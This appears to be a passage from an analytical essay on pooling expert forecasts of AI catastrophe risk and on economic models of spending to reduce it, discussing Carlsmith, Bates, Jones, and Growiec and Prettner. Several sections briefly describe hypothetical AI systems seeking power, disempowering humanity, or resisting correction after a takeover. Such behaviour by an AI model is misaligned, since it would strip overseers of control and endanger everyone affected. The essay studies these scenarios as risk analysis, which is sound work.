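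High answers keep the mean well above the median. When AI Impacts combined three wordings of the question, the mean was 18.2%, with 51% of respondents giving at least 10% and 26% giving at least 25%. Respondents who answered below 25% contribute at most about 11 percentage points to that mean, so the other 26% contribute at least 7. If everyone in that top group had answered 90%, the mean would have been far higher, but the median would have stayed the same.

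Nine in ten of the people invited did not reply, and their views may differ from those of the respondents. In an online discussion of the 2023 round, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered what would follow if people worried about AI were three times as likely to reply. About 40% of respondents had given a probability of at least 10%, so the share among all researchers would be about 20%. The same correction would cut the latest share from 51% to 26%. If the respondents who gave less than 10% averaged between 0% and 5%, the mean would fall from 18% to between 9% and 12%.

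Other biases could push the opposite way or have no clear direction. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it sampled from. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. The leader of the AI Impacts survey replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods.

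Self-selected groups can give much higher figures. At a public event at Harvard, the audience's mean answer to a similar question was 50.5% before it began. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, on the Czech site SMARTmania, describes interviews with current and former staff of AI companies. Geoffrey Irving put the chance of extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda put it at 10% or more. The organizers of the interviews found participants through their own contacts and acknowledge that the sample is not representative.

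Even a perfect sample would not be enough to calculate expected harm, because respondents may have different outcomes in mind. Someone who answers 30% may be thinking mainly of a permanent loss of power, and someone who answers 3% may be thinking of extinction. The covariance between probability and harm would then be negative, and multiplying the mean probability by the world's population would overstate the expected deaths. Answers also depend on the question's wording. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that the share of respondents in 2023 who gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51% across questions.

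Some experts decline to give a number. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts about the chance that AI will cause extinction, or a comparable loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put it at 60–80%, others called it low, and a third group said that too little is known to estimate it. Averaging only the numbers would in effect assign the third group the average of everyone else's estimates, even though they declined to make one.

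### A panel with a narrower question

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines the catastrophe more precisely, as one caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The institute collected forecasts between 19 May and 10 June 2026, asking its panel to consider two scenarios for 2030. Under slow progress, AI is only a capable assistant, while under rapid progress it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The table shows the median expert's forecasts.

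| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These medians set only loose limits on the expected harm. If half the experts give at least 10%, the mean is at least 5%, but could be as high as 55% if the upper half were all certain of catastrophe. A catastrophe could kill anywhere from a tenth of humanity to all of it. With rapid progress, the forecasts for 2100 therefore allow for from about 40 million expected deaths to more than 4 billion.

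The panel also estimated the chance of smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, while the median member of the public gave 35%. A 62% chance corresponds to about one expected event. If the death tolls followed the power law that Cirillo and Taleb fitted to wars, with an exponent of 0.63, events that killed at least 800 million people would be about 35,000 times rarer than events that killed at least 50, which gives a chance of roughly 0.003% by 2050.

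The experts' estimates of 1% and 5% are hundreds of times higher than that. The experts evidently expect an AI catastrophe to have its own causes, rather than being a very large ordinary accident. In their written explanations, the forecasters disagreed about whether earlier, smaller disasters would prompt governments to act in time.

### Multiplying the steps to catastrophe

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took a different approach in a report of 2021. He described six conditions that would together lead to catastrophe by 2070:

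1. People become able to build AI systems powerful enough to be dangerous.
2. They have strong incentives to do so.
3. Systems with goals that suit humanity are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the misaligned systems seek power in harmful ways.
5. Their power grows until they permanently disempower nearly all of humanity.
6. This outcome is an existential catastrophe.

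Each probability is conditional on the earlier conditions holding, so their product is the probability that all six hold. Carlsmith's product was about 5%, which he later raised to about 10%, according to Alex Bates's essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. Small changes to every step can change the product a lot. Six steps at 60% give 4.7%, and six at 80% give 26%. Raising each step by 12%, for example from 60% to 67%, roughly doubles the product.

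*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could survive AI. Scientific obstacles might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful AI arrives anyway, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that would. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The paper counts near-extinction and the loss of meaningful human choice as destruction too, and considers the next few thousand years.

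They conclude that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence in these stories to rule out any significant risk. If each of the four stories has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 6.25%. Reducing it below 1% requires each story to have about a 68% chance of success, and reducing it below one in a million requires about 97%. People could dispute whether 68% is unreasonably confident, but 97% for all four is a strong claim about events that nobody has seen.

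The overall risk also depends on whether the four safeguards share a weakness. Cappelen and colleagues compare them to slices of Swiss cheese, where the danger depends on how the holes line up. Suppose each safeguard's probability of failure is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If the four probabilities are independent, the overall risk is again 6.25%. If one unknown fact, such as how well governments and companies cooperate, makes all four 10% or all four 90%, the risk is half of 0.1⁴ plus half of 0.9⁴, or about 33%.

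In the second case, each failure is evidence that the next safeguard will fail too. The probability that a safeguard fails, given that all earlier ones failed, is 50% for the first, 82% for the second, 89% for the third and 90% for the fourth. Someone who estimated all four at 50% would have the right average for each safeguard taken alone but would understate the risk that all four fail by a factor of five.

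### Pooling three forecasts

Suppose three experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 5% and 50%, and the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. Common ways of combining the forecasts give very different expected harms.

| Summary | Probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 18.4% | 1.5 billion |
| Median | 5% | 400 million |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.6% | 290 million |

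The *odds* of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Here the odds are about 0.001, 0.053 and 1. Their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is 0.0375, which converts back to a probability of 0.0375/1.0375, or 3.6%.

If the three forecasts are rival hypotheses with equal weight, expected harm depends on their average, 18.4%, just as the water company had to average the breakdown rates of pumps from the two factories. An insurer who charged a premium of 3.6%, which might look like a sensible compromise between the three forecasts, would expect to lose about 15p on every £1 of cover.

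Forecasts can also be treated as faulty measurements of a single quantity, the probability that the available evidence supports, rather than as rival hypotheses. The median is then useful because one careless answer barely affects it. If the most pessimistic expert had said 95% instead of 50%, the arithmetic mean would rise to 33%, but the median would still be 5%.

A similar argument supports the geometric mean of odds. Suppose each expert makes an error in the logarithm of the odds, and errors of the same size in either direction are equally likely. Averaging the logarithms tends to cancel these errors, and converting the average back to odds gives the geometric mean. On this scale, the gap between 0.1% and 1% is as large as the gap between 9% and 50%. Differences among small probabilities barely affect the arithmetic mean. If the most optimistic expert said one in a million instead of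 0.1%, the arithmetic mean would still be 18.3%, but the geometric mean of odds would give 0.37%.

The sensitivity of the geometric mean of the odds to a very low estimate is useful if the person giving that estimate has good reasons, but harmful if she is overconfident. A single answer of 0% makes the mean zero, and answers of both 0% and 100% leave it undefined. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that researchers' answers in the 2023 round ranged from 0% to 100%, so anyone pooling their odds this way has to alter the extreme answers first.

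If experts have separate evidence, the best combined forecast can lie outside the range of their estimates. Suppose two experts both begin at 50%, and each finds independent evidence that divides the odds by nine, lowering her estimate to 10%. Someone who has both pieces of evidence should divide the odds by 81, which gives about 1.2%. Experts who have read the same papers, however, have mostly the same evidence, and counting it twice would be a mistake.

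Forecasters can compare the methods on weather or elections by checking forecasts against outcomes, but they cannot do this for human extinction. Someone who is unsure how to treat the three forecasts can apply the averaging rule again. If she gives equal weight to 18.4% and 3.6% being right, her probability is 11%, and she should use that figure to calculate expected harm.

### Bates's simulation of low-risk and high-risk worlds

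Bates, who has a background in health economics, wrote his essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic organization. He argued that forecasters overestimate the risk from AI because they ignore uncertainty about the separate steps. To test this, he surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as full or marginal experts. He assumed that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level abilities across most tasks, or AGI) would be invented, and he treated an out-of-control AI separately from one that people misuse on purpose.

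| Condition, assuming the earlier ones hold | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| Its power grows until it disempowers nearly all of humanity | 57.0% |
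| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| All six | 18.7% |

Bates then borrowed a method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had used it to study why humanity has seen no sign of alien civilizations. A computer picks one respondent's answer to the first question at random, another's to the second and so on, and multiplies the six numbers. Bates repeated this 5,000 times and treated each product as the level of risk in one possible world.

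A single low answer makes the whole product low. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% does not raise it. About 51% of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, while about 5% had a risk of 50% or more. Bates presented the geometric mean, 1.6%, as his headline estimate and put the simple mean at perhaps around 15%.

When the draws are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means. Apart from random variation and small adjustments to the data, the simulation's mean therefore had to equal the 18.7% that Bates started with. The uncertainty he added lowered the median and the geometric mean, but it was no reason to lower the expected harm of a single catastrophe.

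The comparison with alien life shows where the argument goes wrong. Bates quotes an example by the blogger Scott Alexander in which God tosses a coin and creates 10 billion alien civilizations on heads and none on tails. The expected number is 5 billion, but the chance of there being none is one half, so the expected number is a poor guide to whether any exist. In the AI model, the quantity that varies between worlds is already a probability, so its arithmetic mean is the overall chance of catastrophe. If a coin toss decided between certain catastrophe and complete safety, the chance of catastrophe would be one half, but the geometric mean would be zero.

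The distribution can still matter for decisions. Suppose the risk is 1% with weight 0.8 and 70% with weight 0.2, so the mean is 14.8%. A catastrophe costs 100 units, and a safeguard that costs 10 units would prevent it. Without further information, the safeguard is worth buying, for a total cost of 10 units. If research could first reveal the true level of risk, people would buy the safeguard only in the high-risk case. The expected cost would then be 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 units, so the research would be worth up to 7.2 units. Bates recommends that funders spend more on finding out which kind of world this is, and that recommendation does not depend on the 1.6%.

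His distribution would also matter if humanity had to survive several dangerous systems. Bates notes that his model covers only one AGI and may go badly wrong if containing the first does not contain the next. Suppose ten systems each carry the same risk. If that risk is known to be 18.7%, the chance of surviving all ten is 13%. Averaged across his simulated worlds, the chance is at least 37%, because 51% of those worlds have a risk below 3% and so at least a 74% chance of survival. As with the two hazard rates that both averaged 1%, spreading out the possible risks around the same average improves the odds of surviving repeated exposure without changing the danger from the first system.

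The simulation also assumes that answers to different questions are independent. Suppose one expert gives 90% for each of two steps and another gives 10% for each. Multiplying each expert's own answers gives 81% and 1%, with a mean of 41%. Mixing the two experts' answers at random gives 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%, with a mean of 25%. The geometric mean is 9% in both cases, so comparing geometric means would not show the difference.

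Bates's own data suggest that people who are pessimistic about one step are usually pessimistic about the others. When he asked people directly for the overall risk, their average answer was 23.2%, compared with 18.7% from multiplying the steps. Among the experts, the averages were 39.1% and 29.6%. Correlated pessimism could explain these gaps, although some people may simply have multiplied badly. Bates calls multiplying the steps "incredibly brittle" when they are correlated.

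Another weakness is that the spread comes from disagreement between people. A respondent who says 60% may be very confident in that figure or may have picked it for lack of a better one, and the survey did not let people say which. The simulation combines one person's view of alignment with another's view of containment, so it may create worlds that no respondent believes in. Adding respondents would not narrow the distribution, whereas it should if the answers were independent measurements of the same thing. Bates himself thinks the weakest part of the argument is the premise that a survey of this community provides a reliable distribution of the risk.

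The spread between forecasters can also be too small. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Their median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, far closer together than the researchers' answers. If the models learned their answers from much the same texts, 241 of them provide little more evidence than one, and Bates's method would understate the uncertainty.

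He also had to change answers of 0% to 1% and 100% to 99%, because certainty has no finite odds. The geometric mean depends on this choice. If one of the 42 answers to each question had been 0%, replacing it with 0.01% instead of 1% would have cut the geometric mean by about half but barely changed the arithmetic mean.

### Arrival dates

The date when advanced AI arrives affects how much time people have to prepare, and estimating it raises the problem of infinite expectations again. In one of the survival stories, scientific obstacles stop progress for good. Anyone who gives this story any weight has an infinite expected waiting time, even if they are 99% sure that powerful AI will arrive next year.

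Forecasters avoid infinite expectations by giving medians. AI Impacts asks when there will be an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Portfolio, the combined answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. A median date can exist even if the event might never happen, but only if the event has at least a 50% chance of happening eventually.

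Another solution is to give a date on the assumption that the event occurs. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for its smaller disaster, the one that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it does happen, a 50% chance of happening by 2035. Someone who holds both median views gives the disaster a 31% chance by 2035 and thinks it becomes as likely as not at some point between 2035 and 2050. A reader who remembers only "2035" may mistake it for that point.

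Turning survey answers into a curve over dates also requires judgement. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that respondents give only a few pairs of years and probabilities. The analyst has to fit a continuous distribution to each person's answers and then combine the distributions. These choices affect medians somewhat and can determine whether a mean exists.

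In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, by which he roughly means AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, so he gives a 50% chance of waiting longer than 12 years and a 10% chance of waiting longer than 100. A power law through those two points has a tail exponent of about 0.76, which makes the expected wait infinite even if AI is certain to arrive. A log-normal curve fitted to the same forecast gives an expected wait of about 48 years, and Ord's figures are not enough to determine which curve is right.

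He argues against using any single date to summarize a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. Well-informed people disagree about the timing, and he thinks it unreasonable to assume that one's own side is right. Many of the people who disagree also have broad distributions. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, known for expecting powerful AI soon, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But Kokotajlo gives it only a 27% chance of arriving by 2028, his most likely year, and his 80% interval extends beyond 2050.

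Ord thinks planners should therefore prepare for early arrival without abandoning slower projects. He considers a book that takes five years to have an effect, and gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time. If its arrival would make the book worthless, the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. This calculation uses only the probability of arrival before one deadline, so it gives the same answer whether the expected date is 2074 or infinitely far away.

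One objection is that some of the disagreement Ord relies on may come from differing definitions. His examples include forecasts for replacing 99% of remote jobs, for AI that learns on the job like a person, and for machines that do every task. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the median date was 2042 when people were asked about every task but 2098 when they were asked about automating every occupation. Combining answers to different questions broadens a distribution without showing that anyone is more uncertain about a particular event. Ord accepts that people define these terms differently and warns about comparing their dates.

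The objection narrows his distribution but probably leaves it wide. Kokotajlo's interval of more than two decades applies to a single definition. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on a range of questions about AI, roughly half of the total variation came from uncertainty within each expert's forecast and half from disagreement between experts. If the same split applied to arrival dates, removing all the disagreement would reduce the standard deviation by only about 30%.

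Using a single date can also hide the connection between speed and danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave median estimates for 2100 of a 10% chance of catastrophe with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress. If someone accepts those estimates, gives rapid progress a one-in-four chance and otherwise expects slow progress, her overall risk estimate is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. If she planned only for slow progress because it is more likely, she would assume a risk of 2%, although rapid progress accounts for more than 60% of the total risk.

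## What do economic models say about spending to avert AI catastrophe?

A budget for averting catastrophe depends on the value of what would be lost as well as the probability of losing it. Economists who model extinction from AI usually give death a fixed utility of zero and infer the value of being alive from what people pay to reduce their own risk of dying. This makes extinction a large but finite loss, so uncertainty about its probability cannot make the expected loss infinite.

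### Valuing a year of life

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the value of a statistical life that American policymakers use, about $10 million. Spread over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might still live, this is $250,000 a year, about six times average consumption per person.

He measures consumption c so that today's American average is 1, and uses the utility function

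u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), or ū + ln c if γ = 1.

Here γ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which Weitzman called η, and ū is a constant that makes life better than death. The value of a year of life, in years of consumption, is v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c) × c), where u′(c) is marginal utility. Jones chooses ū so that v is 6 today. With γ = 2, this gives ū = 7 and u(c) = 7 − 1/c. Utility is 6 today and stays below 7 however rich people become.

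The constant ū serves the same purpose as Weitzman's floor on consumption. With γ = 2, utility falls to the level of death when consumption is one seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Taken literally, the formula implies that many lives in poor countries are worse than death, so it is better suited to the average American than to humanity as a whole.

### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

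Jones's simplest model supposes that AI raises consumption by a rate g for each year that people use it, but carries a risk δ of killing everyone in each of those years. An extra year of use gains a fraction g of consumption and loses, in expectation, δ × v(c). People should therefore continue until

v(c) = g/δ.

Suppose g is 10%, a growth rate that some observers think AI could achieve, and δ is 1%, a risk that Jones calls "completely made up". The value of a year of life, v, then has to rise from 6 to 10 before people stop using the AI. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), v rises only with ln c, so they continue for 40 years. Consumption grows 55-fold, and the chance of extinction over that period is one in three. With γ = 2, they stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If δ is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below the starting value of 6, so they should not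 use the AI at all with either value of γ.

A second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble when AI arrives. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that Jones's planner would accept in exchange for each benefit.

| Risk aversion γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
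|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ = 2, infinite consumption raises yearly utility only from 6 to 7. If consumption would otherwise stay at its present level forever, that gain would justify a one-in-seven risk of extinction. Ordinary growth would eventually produce much of the same gain, so the acceptable risk is half as large, at 7.1%. If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption has infinite utility, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones finds unappealing.

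Longer lives have much more effect than higher consumption because they are not subject to diminishing marginal utility. Jones discounts future years by an effective 2%, half of which is the death rate, so the future is worth 1/0.02 = 50 years at full weight. Halving the death rate lowers the discount to 1.5% and raises the value of the future to 67 years. A planner would accept a 25% risk of extinction for that gain alone.

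In the model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people think the chance of extinction is worse. Adopting that view would lower the acceptable risk.

### How much to spend

These models are about whether to accept the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that people will develop AI anyway and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. He was struck that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in 2020 when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3% from Covid-19, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

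In the model, people spend a share x of their income for T years. Extinction may then happen once, with probability

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

The risk without any spending is δ₀, and φ is the fraction of it that spending could ever remove. The constant α measures how well spending works. Jones sets it through ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that a full year's GDP would eliminate, so that α = −T × ln(1 − ξ). People choose x to maximize

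u(1 − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV,

where V is the value of the rest of their lives and β discounts it. At the best x, the last dollar spent on safety is worth as much as a dollar of consumption:

e^(αx) = αφδ₀ × βV/u′(1 − x).

In Jones's baseline, the risk of AI catastrophe is 1% and half of it is removable. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, and people have ten years to act. Risk aversion is 2, and the model gives no weight to future generations. The optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year, which reduces the risk to 0.67%. Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

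| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% |
| Twenty years to prepare | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% |

Risk aversion matters much less here than in the growth models. Solving the same equation gives 18% with γ = 1 and 14% with γ = 3. The value of life stays fixed while γ changes, and the benefits of AI are not part of the choice.

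Jones also ran 10 million simulations with parameters drawn from wide ranges, including a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs and zero in a third, mostly those where the risk was low and spending was ineffective.

Jones's baseline result, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years, is inconsistent with the value he assigns to life. The spending would cost about 1.6 years' GDP, but by his figures, eliminating all of the removable risk is worth only 0.6 of a year's GDP. His March 2025 draft appears to measure spending in decades of GDP but the value of life in years of consumption. Measuring both in decades divides the value of life by ten, which has the same effect on the result as dividing the risk by ten.

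With consistent units, the first dollar spent against a 1% risk buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%. The figures Jones gives for risks of 0.5%, 1% and 2% then apply to risks of 5%, 10% and 20%. His case for heavy spending therefore holds at the 10% risk that the median AI researcher gives, if spending works as well as he assumes, but not at the 1% he chose as a cautious baseline. According to Gilson (2026), Jones does not claim to know the exact right number.

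### The weight on future generations

Jones gets the figure of 29.5% by adding one future generation, equal in size to the present population, and valuing each member's life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old today. This triples V. Giving future generations more weight pushes spending towards 100% of GDP. At a 10% risk in consistent units, multiplying V by 1,000 gives spending of 77% of GDP, and multiplying it by a million gives 98.5%.

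Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, see such results as a reason for governments not to base their case for spending on the far future. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes, and that the longtermist argument goes too far, because following it would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

In the growth model, caring more about the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, reducing the effective discount rate from 2% to 0.55% lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because more is at stake. But if AI also halves the death rate, the discount rate falls further to 0.05%, the future is worth 2,000 years instead of 182, and the planner would accept a 91% chance of extinction.

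The expected value of the future is infinite if the effective discount rate has a uniform prior starting at zero, just as the expected wait is infinite when the hazard rate is unknown.

### Growiec and Prettner on the tolerable risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, allow disaster to come long after AI arrives. AI becomes able to do every economically valuable task with probability p₁, takes control of the main decisions with probability p₂, and has goals that conflict with human welfare with probability p₃. Even if its goals are good at first, they may go wrong later and resist correction, with probability p₄. The chance of doom is

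p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If all four probabilities are 50%, the probability of doom is 19% and the chance of a safe AI running a fast-growing economy is about 6%. If they are 100%, 30%, 30% and 50%, the probability of doom is 20%, but the chance of the good outcome is 10.5%. The probability of doom alone therefore does not determine whether the gamble is worthwhile.

Their utility function is (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ), where θ is risk aversion and C is consumption as a multiple of a minimum at which life is no better than death. The numbers that follow come from the paper's first version, of March 2025. With θ = 2, a 3% discount rate and growth of 30% a year after an AI takeover, their planner would accept:

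- an immediate risk of extinction only if it is below about one in 100,000;
- certain extinction only if it comes at least 379 years later;
- a risk that keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption under no circumstances.

The first figure is thousands of times stricter than Jones's, although γ and θ are both 2, because it rests on a much higher value of life. The published results fit a starting consumption of about 47,000 times the minimum. If the minimum is one dollar, that is roughly a rich country's annual consumption per person. A year of life is then worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's calibration, and people are already so near the upper limit of utility that even explosive growth would add almost nothing to their utility. Setting the value of a year of life at six in the same equations raises the tolerable immediate risk to about 8% and shortens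 the time until extinction becomes acceptable to about 85 years.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate what people would pay to eliminate the risk. With logarithmic utility, which they consider conservative, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption in every future year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. If consumption grows by 30% a year, that sets them back only seven years. The 87.5% is the most they would pay for complete safety, whereas Jones's model accounts for how much safety each dollar buys.

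Economic papers on spending to avert AI catastrophe conclude that humanity is spending far too little, and cite an estimate that work on catastrophic AI risk received about $50 million in 2020. Jones's paper describes spending 1% of American GDP, about $270 billion a year, as justified in most of its scenarios.

### When the probability is uncertain

Expected welfare in Jones's spending model is linear in the risk δ₀, so if the other parameters are known, only the mean of δ₀ affects the best amount to spend. In consistent units, someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0% or 20% should spend 15.8% of GDP, the same as if the risk were known to be 10%.

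Each run of Jones's simulations draws a set of parameters and finds the best spending for someone who knows them. In the example, that person would spend nothing if the risk were 0% and 23.2% if it were 20%, an average of 11.6%. The average over the simulations is therefore not the best amount for someone who has to decide before knowing the risk. Similarly, the runs with zero spending don't imply that an uncertain planner has a one-in-three chance of being right to spend nothing.

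Recommended spending depends heavily on how forecasts are pooled. For the three forecasts in the previous section, the recommended amount in the same model is about 22% of GDP using the arithmetic mean (18.4%), about 8% using the median (5%), and about 5% using the geometric mean of odds (3.6%).

Uncertainty about effectiveness does not average out in this way. Suppose the risk is 10% and spending a year's GDP would eliminate either 10% or 90% of the removable part, with equal probability. The average is 50%, as in the baseline, but the best amount to spend falls from 15.8% to 8.9% of GDP. This is because a small amount of spending eliminates much of the removable risk if safety work is very effective, and extra money achieves little if it is ineffective.

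The best amount to spend also depends on whether spending helps least in the most dangerous worlds. Consider two equally likely cases, a 2% risk of which 90% is removable and an 18% risk of which 10% is removable. The mean risk is 10% and the mean removable fraction is one half, but the best amount is only about 4.7%. If the removable fractions are swapped, the means stay the same but the best amount rises to about 21%. Jones's simulations draw the two parameters independently, so they leave out this covariance.

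With repeated exposure, the spread of the risk matters too. In the model where people choose how many years to use AI, suppose the yearly risk is either 0% or 2%, with equal weight. For γ = 2, the best period is five years, slightly longer than the 4.5 years for a known 1%. With logarithmic utility, expected utility after T years is proportional to

(0.5 + 0.5e^(−0.02T)) × (6 + 0.1T),

which keeps rising for ever. The best period changes from 40 years to infinity, because half of the weight is on a world where using AI is perfectly safe and its benefits have no limit.

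### Does the dismal theorem apply to AI?

Neither Jones nor Growiec and Prettner prove a version of Weitzman's theorem for AI. In *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Naudé (2022) lists better tools for fat-tailed catastrophic risks among tasks for future research. Weitzman only mentioned computer systems in his list of other dangers.

Some of the conditions that worried Weitzman are present. Growiec and Prettner find no historical precedents or close analogies from which to estimate the probability of doom, and Jones had to invent a figure for the yearly risk. But ignorance about a probability is not enough for Weitzman's theorem, because the expected loss can be infinite only if the possible losses have no limit. If extinction is the worst outcome and is equivalent to each person losing 180 years of consumption, the expected loss per person cannot exceed 180 years of consumption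 under any proper prior.

Such a loss could come from a future in which people survive. Growiec and Prettner count a permanent, drastically worse existence as an existential catastrophe, and mention physical and mental suffering under AI rule. But they assume that consumption never falls below the minimum, so their formulas exclude anything worse than death. Jones's formula has no such restriction. With u(c) = 7 − 1/c, surviving on 1% of present consumption has a utility of −93. That is a loss of 99 units, compared with 6 for extinction, so a 1% chance of that future is as bad as a 16.5% chance of extinction.

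If survivors' consumption could fall arbitrarily close to zero, and its logarithm had a power-law tail, Weitzman's calculation would apply unchanged and expected utility would be minus infinity. Applying the theorem to AI would require reasons to believe both that people could be kept alive in ever worse conditions and that the probability of those conditions falls slowly enough as they worsen. Death from starvation limits how low consumption can fall, which is how Weitzman interprets the floor, but it does not obviously limit other kinds of suffering.

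With γ above 1, the utility from AI's possible benefits is bounded and cannot offset an infinite loss. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), a positive chance of infinite consumption has infinite value. If the lower tail is also heavy enough to make the expected loss infinite, the expected utility of developing AI is undefined, as in the Pasadena game.

In November 2022, Naudé called existential risk from AI "still science fiction", but he urged economists to contribute more to the subject because he feared that the "Pascalian fanaticism" of longtermism would discredit it. He argued that AI systems built to maximize expected utility in narrow settings pose little existential threat, and that using expected utility properly requires either bounding utility or ignoring very small probabilities. Either approach would prevent the infinite result without making a 10% risk small, and Jones's case for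 spending does not rely on tiny probabilities.

People may also be able to learn about the danger and stop, an option that Weitzman's basic model does not include. Jones suggests that it may be best to delay AI until further work can no longer reduce the risk. The forum post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* extends his model to include pauses. According to an August 2025 correction, an error in the original code had hidden some of the best solutions, and the corrected code favours a pause in some cases.

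Waiting to learn how risky AI is can have a large value compared with the gain from AI. In Jones's one-time gamble with γ = 2 and 10% growth, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%. If the actual risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, the mean of 10% is above that limit, and the planner should refuse. If the planner could first learn the actual risk through research, they would go ahead only if it were 1%. Expected welfare would then be about 2% higher than without AI, compared with about 5% higher if AI were completely safe.

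This gain depends on being able to stop after learning the answer. Growiec and Prettner expect an AI takeover to be irreversible and think a system with flawed goals would resist correction. On their account, people have to learn about the risk before handing over control, and surviving the first years afterwards would not prove the system was safe.
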